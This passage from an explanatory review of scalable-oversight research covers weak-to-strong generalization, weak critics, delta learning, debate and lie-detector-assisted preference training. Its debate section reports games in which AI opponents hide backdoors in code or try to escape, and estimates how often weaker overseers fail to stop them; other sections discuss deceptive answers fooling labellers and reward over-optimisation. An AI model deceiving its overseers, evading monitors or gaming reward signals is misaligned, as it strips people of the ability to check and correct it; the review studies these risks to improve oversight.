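The result is the share of the gap that the learner recovers:

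$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{learner}} - a_{\text{overseer}}}{a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{overseer}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, and $a_{\text{best}}$ comes from step 3. If a learner reaches 70% when trained on labels from a 60% accurate overseer, and would have reached 80% with correct labels, it has recovered half of the gap. A learner that only matches its overseer recovers none of it.

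Burns and colleagues name two ways in which this setup is probably too easy. First, large models learn from so much human writing that a future learner may be very good at predicting what a human labeller will say, including the mistakes, but it has had much less practice predicting a small model's mistakes. Second, the large models had probably seen human-level answers to similar tasks during pretraining, which makes the ability easy to bring out. Pretraining text would not include examples of superhuman abilities.

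When the task is to write what a particular reader wants, that reader's judgment defines success, even if the reader is a weak writer. The preferences of a small model standing in for that reader don't define success, so these experiments are better evidence about tasks with right answers than about matters of taste.

### How much can a learner get from weak labels?

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. The stronger model beat its weaker overseer in nearly every pairing, but the share of the gap it recovered depended heavily on the task.

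| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the learner grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak overseers, often over 50% for the largest learners | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest overseers, over 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Predicting human preferences between chatbot replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

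On the language tasks, the learner already had the abilities it needed, and the labels only had to indicate which ones to use. Larger learners copied fewer of the overseer's errors than smaller ones did, although the training rewarded copying. Burns and colleagues strengthened this tendency by adding a term to the loss that rewards the learner for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest overseer and the largest learner, the added term raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

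The third task is closest to preference feedback because the learner was trained as a reward model. When the gap between overseer and learner was large, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data because it began to learn the overseer's errors. Fine-tuning the learner on the chatbot replies beforehand, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at peak accuracy brought the share to between 30% and 40%. But finding that peak requires correct labels, which a developer with only a weak overseer would not have.

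Burns and colleagues leave open why preferences did so much worse than the language tasks. Pretraining may prepare a model better for recognising a cheerful review than for applying a company's labelling guidelines. The benefit from seeing the replies beforehand fits this explanation. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), supports the warning about long training. It also finds that the overseer must do well on new examples and be confident only when it is likely to be right.

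### Can a weaker critic help?

A critic has an easier job than a labeller in one respect, because it doesn't have to decide which answer is right. It can help by pointing out a missing condition or a case the learner should check. Jin, Li and colleagues tested this at Rutgers University in June 2026, in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The learner answered a question, a smaller model criticised the answer, and the learner revised it after seeing the critique. This stage involved no training. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

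| Test | Learner | Critic | Single answer | Refined answer | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 50.5 | 52.0 | 3% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 61.6 | 72.1 | 27% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.7 | 75.0 | 12% |

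The critic solved only 40% of the AIME problems by itself, so a model can apparently help with problems it could not solve. But the gain is two problems out of 60 on AIME and about three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, and both could be luck. Only the IFEval gain is too large to be due to chance.

The paper also repeats the process up to 16 times per question and counts a success if any answer is right. By this measure, critiques raised the GPQA score from 83.8% to 90.4%. This is weak evidence because GPQA is multiple-choice. With four options, 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time, so the score can rise merely because critiques make the learner change its answer more often.

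A more serious problem is that the learner never revises without a critique. It writes the refined answer with its first attempt in view, but that answer is compared with a single attempt, so some of the improvement could come from trying again rather than from the critique. Saunders and colleagues included direct refinement, or revision without a critique, in their 2022 experiments for this reason. In *Constitutional AI*, large models revised about as well without a critique as with one.

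Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the second look accounts for much of the gain on IFEval. They gave the learner the worst critiques they could find, choosing where possible one that had led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The learner still scored 68.3%, compared with 61.6% for a single attempt, so about two thirds of the gain remained. A learner that rereads its instructions may notice a requirement it forgot, whatever the critic wrote. However, some of these critiques may have been harmless, since not every prompt had one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

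Extra attempts alone don't explain the IFEval result, though. Two rounds of critique and refinement produced at least one correct answer for 79.7% of the prompts, compared with 77.8% for 16 independent answers. Revising clearly helped, but it's unknown how much of the improvement came from the critic.

On GPQA, the quality of the critiques mattered more. Over 16 answers, the learner scored 92.4% with the best critiques and 83.3% with the worst, slightly below its 83.8% without critiques. But the researchers needed the correct answers to tell good critiques from bad ones, and a critique that happened to name the right option would help whatever the learner's first answer was.

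### Training on a weak critic's comments

Jin and colleagues then trained learners to answer without the critic. Their method resembles SDPO, except that the feedback is a weak model's critique. The learner writes eight answers to each question, the critic comments on each, and the learner refines its answers. A critique stays in the training data only if the refined answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. Training then moves the learner's predictions towards those it makes when it can see the critique.

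On IFEval, Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 68.7%, averaged over eight answers per prompt. This gain was about two thirds of what it had gained from seeing critiques directly. In science, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 129 questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The 42.7% figure is the best of ten measurements on those 121 test questions, so the lasting gain may be only about one percentage point.

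The filter weakens the claim further because it checks whether each refined answer is correct, which a weak overseer can't do. Developers with such a check could instead use it as an outcome reward and train with GRPO, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods. The filter also doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong, so a critique that changed nothing could pass. The training results show that a weak critic's comments can be useful when something more reliable selects them. The GPQA results suggest that without that selection, bad critiques would cancel much of the benefit.

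### Can two weak answers teach a strong learner?

Weak preferences have an advantage over weak labels because a judgment about which of two answers is better can be correct and informative even if the learner could have written a better answer than either. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a learner can improve by learning from the difference between two weak answers.

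They first showed the effect with a trivial feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81, turning almost every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, the average was about one. The model moved in the preferred direction far beyond the better example, which is also a danger because the pairs set no limit on how far it should go.

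Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training. The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet had preference training. For each prompt, two smaller models wrote answers, and the researchers counted the answer from the larger of the two as the winner, without using a judge. The scores are averages over 11 tests.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Learner's score |
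|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original data, in which much stronger models wrote and judged the answers. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the winning answers from a set of weak pairs lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while using DPO on the same pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

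Preferences still lost value as the models that produced them fell further below the learner. In both Qwen pairs, the winning model was about 12 points above the losing one. But the learner gained 6.2 points when the winners came from a model at about its own level, and 2.1 points when they came from a model 11 points below it.

A simplified theory in the same paper gives a reason. Suppose the learner and the two models that supply the answers are all linear classifiers, which sort examples into two classes with a weighted sum. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a classifier's weights point in the same direction as the perfect ones, so that $\alpha = 1$ means no errors. The useful part of the training signal is then

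$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2),$$

where $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_l$ belong to the sources of the winning and losing answers and $\alpha_0$ to the learner. Both sources can be worse than the learner and the signal will still be positive.

For example, sources with 70% and 60% accuracy have $\alpha$ values of 0.59 and 0.31. A learner with 80% accuracy has $\alpha_0 = 0.81$ and gets a useful signal of 0.096 from this pair. A learner with 95% accuracy gets only 0.007, about a fourteenth as much. The learner also picks up some of the sources' errors, and training helps only if the useful signal is larger than this noise. A fixed source of preferences therefore becomes less useful as learners improve, much as Hou and colleagues found with their fixed reward model.

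### The limits of comparing by size

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues got much worse results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026). Their main comparison used preference data built for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The original data, with answers from many models ranked by an AI judge, raised the learner's average on four tests by 4.8 points. When they used answers from a single pair of models instead and labeled the larger model's answer as preferred, the average fell by 0.1 points. Six other learners, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better when trained on the original data.

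They blame style. If the same model writes every winning answer, the learner can satisfy the training objective by copying that model's habits. Suppose a habit appears in a share $p_w$ of the larger model's answers and $p_l$ of the smaller one's. Someone who looked only at this habit could identify the winner with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|.$$

If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bold type alone identifies the winner 75% of the time. Collecting more answer pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. In one of the Qwen3 model pairs, the winner was the longer answer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. Formatting alone distinguished the two models' answers to mathematics questions almost perfectly in one model pair.

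Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four learners tested. The average gain for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results remained well below those from judged data.

The study is a better test of whether model size can replace judging answer quality than of whether weak answers can teach, because some of the answers came from models with up to 32 billion parameters, far stronger than the learners. Geng and colleagues had also seen failures with strong sources, when they paired a 72-billion-parameter model with ones of 14 or 32 billion. So weak comparisons can still teach a stronger learner, but somebody probably has to judge the quality of the answers. A person could do this for answers within their own ability, even if the learner is now more capable than they are. Neither study tested this with human labels.

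### Can debate make up for a weak judge?

Critiques can help people judge answers, but a single critic may be wrong or misleading. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and criticise each other, and the overseer picks the winner. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), again using weaker models in place of human judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from a 7-billion-parameter model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

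The experimenters compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Debate gave more accurate verdicts on all nine tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant was told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Against the harder baseline of the judge answering alone, debate was clearly more accurate only on reading tasks in which the debaters could see the passage and the judge could not. Even on those tasks, it was no more accurate than letting the judge read the passage. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

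The results were more encouraging for debate when the models chose which side to defend. Judges believed a consultant about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so training on their verdicts would reward a learner's mistakes along with its successes. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice in debates. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of human judges' errors in consultancy arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence, which an opponent has a reason to bring up.

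Stronger debaters also made the judges somewhat more accurate, as a developer whose models keep getting stronger would hope. But Kenton and colleagues only measured the judges' verdicts and didn't train a model on them. Such training could teach debaters to win in ways that don't help judges reach the right answer.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how success depends on the capability gap between overseer and model. They had models play debate and three other games in which an overseer tries to beat an opponent by finding a backdoor hidden in a program, identifying the liar in the party game Mafia, or stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated story. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role, then fitted lines showing how these ratings rose with the model's general ability.

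They used these lines to estimate how often an overseer succeeds against an opponent 400 Elo points above it in general ability, a lead that would win about 91% of direct comparisons. The overseer succeeds about half the time in debate and only about 9% to 14% of the time in the other games, and less often against stronger opponents. These estimates already allow the overseer to work in steps, using models of intermediate strength. They also depend on simple curves fitted to artificial games.

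Results differed between the games because greater capability helped the two sides unequally. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the backdoor game, opponents gained more from capability than overseers did, mainly because more of their backdoors worked at all. These opponents were told to defeat the overseer, unlike a learner in ordinary training. The figures therefore suggest how quickly different kinds of checking break down, but they don't measure how much a learner would gain from the feedback.

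### Reading the learner's internal activity

A lie detector gives the overseer information that the answer itself may not contain. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to flag answers that looked deceptive. Flagged answers went to a careful, expensive labeller. The rest went to a cheap labeller who was easily fooled and preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. They then trained a reward model on the resulting preferences in the usual way.

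In July 2026 the team reported results for Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. With the detector set to catch nearly all lies, undetected lies fell from about a third of the trained learners' answers to about one in seven as model size increased. The labellers stayed the same, while the learner, the reward model and the detector's source of information all grew. This is one of the few cases in which preference training with a fixed and partly unreliable labeller worked better at larger sizes.

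The detector may not be the only cause of this result. The larger models were already more honest before reinforcement learning, which seems to have offset their reward models' greater ability to learn the cheap labeller's preference for lies. The team simulated both labellers with a fixed rule and could do only a few runs at the largest size. The detector also needs training examples from the kind of task it will be used on. When its training data differed from the task, it could flag a large share of truthful answers, in some cases more than half.

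### When there is no answer key

The critic experiments' greatest weakness was that they relied on correct answers, which don't exist for stories or research plans. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026) studied both. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety. Much stronger Claude Opus models stood in for the human expert.

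Ye and Benton first trained each learner on scores from another copy of the same model, so the overseer was no stronger than the learner. The expert's ratings rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps because of over-optimisation. At the peak, the learner had improved 8% as much on stories, and 39% as much on research plans, as it could have by training on the expert's own scores. They needed the expert to find that peak, so a developer with only the weaker grader would not have known when to stop.

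They then used the expert's feedback to improve the grader, collecting more feedback as the learner changed. Putting the expert's guidance in the grader's prompt recovered at most about 35% of the possible improvement. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written assessments worked much better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the improvement with a twentieth of the expert feedback that direct training used, and the full improvement with a third. For research plans, it recovered the full improvement with a tenth.

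The learner over-optimised sooner against a grader trained only on the expert's scores for the stories than against one trained on the full assessments, which included written reasons. An overseer's reasons can therefore make a grader more robust even when the learner never sees them. But these reasons came from a model much more capable than the learner, so the result supports written feedback from experts and is little evidence about critiques from a weak overseer. Success was also measured by the expert model's ratings, so it is unclear whether readers would have liked the stories more.

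### Which signal weakens first?

Preference labels without critiques are probably the first kind of feedback to lose value when the answers are the stronger model's own best. The overseer has to rank answers that may both be better than anything it could write, and it will tend to favour the more convincing one. Weak preference labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap in the 2023 experiments, and judges in consultancies could not tell honest mistakes from correct answers. Bai and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2022, when their reward model became less accurate as the answers it compared improved.

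Preferences between weaker answers should stay useful for longer, because the overseer can still judge those answers reliably. Their value shrinks more gradually, as the learner has less left to learn from them.

The place of critiques in this order depends on the task. A weak overseer can notice that an answer ignored an instruction or left out a source, and the learner can confirm this by rechecking the answer. On hard reasoning problems, finding the error takes about as much ability as solving the problem, so weak critics help little, as on GPQA and in the small coding experiment by Xie and colleagues.

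This ranking combines experiments with different models and tasks. No experiment collected preferences and critiques from the same weak overseer on the same answers and then widened the gap between overseer and model. Jin and colleagues' learners were only about two to five times the size of their critics. That range is too narrow to show whether the benefit of a critique fades slowly or disappears at some point.
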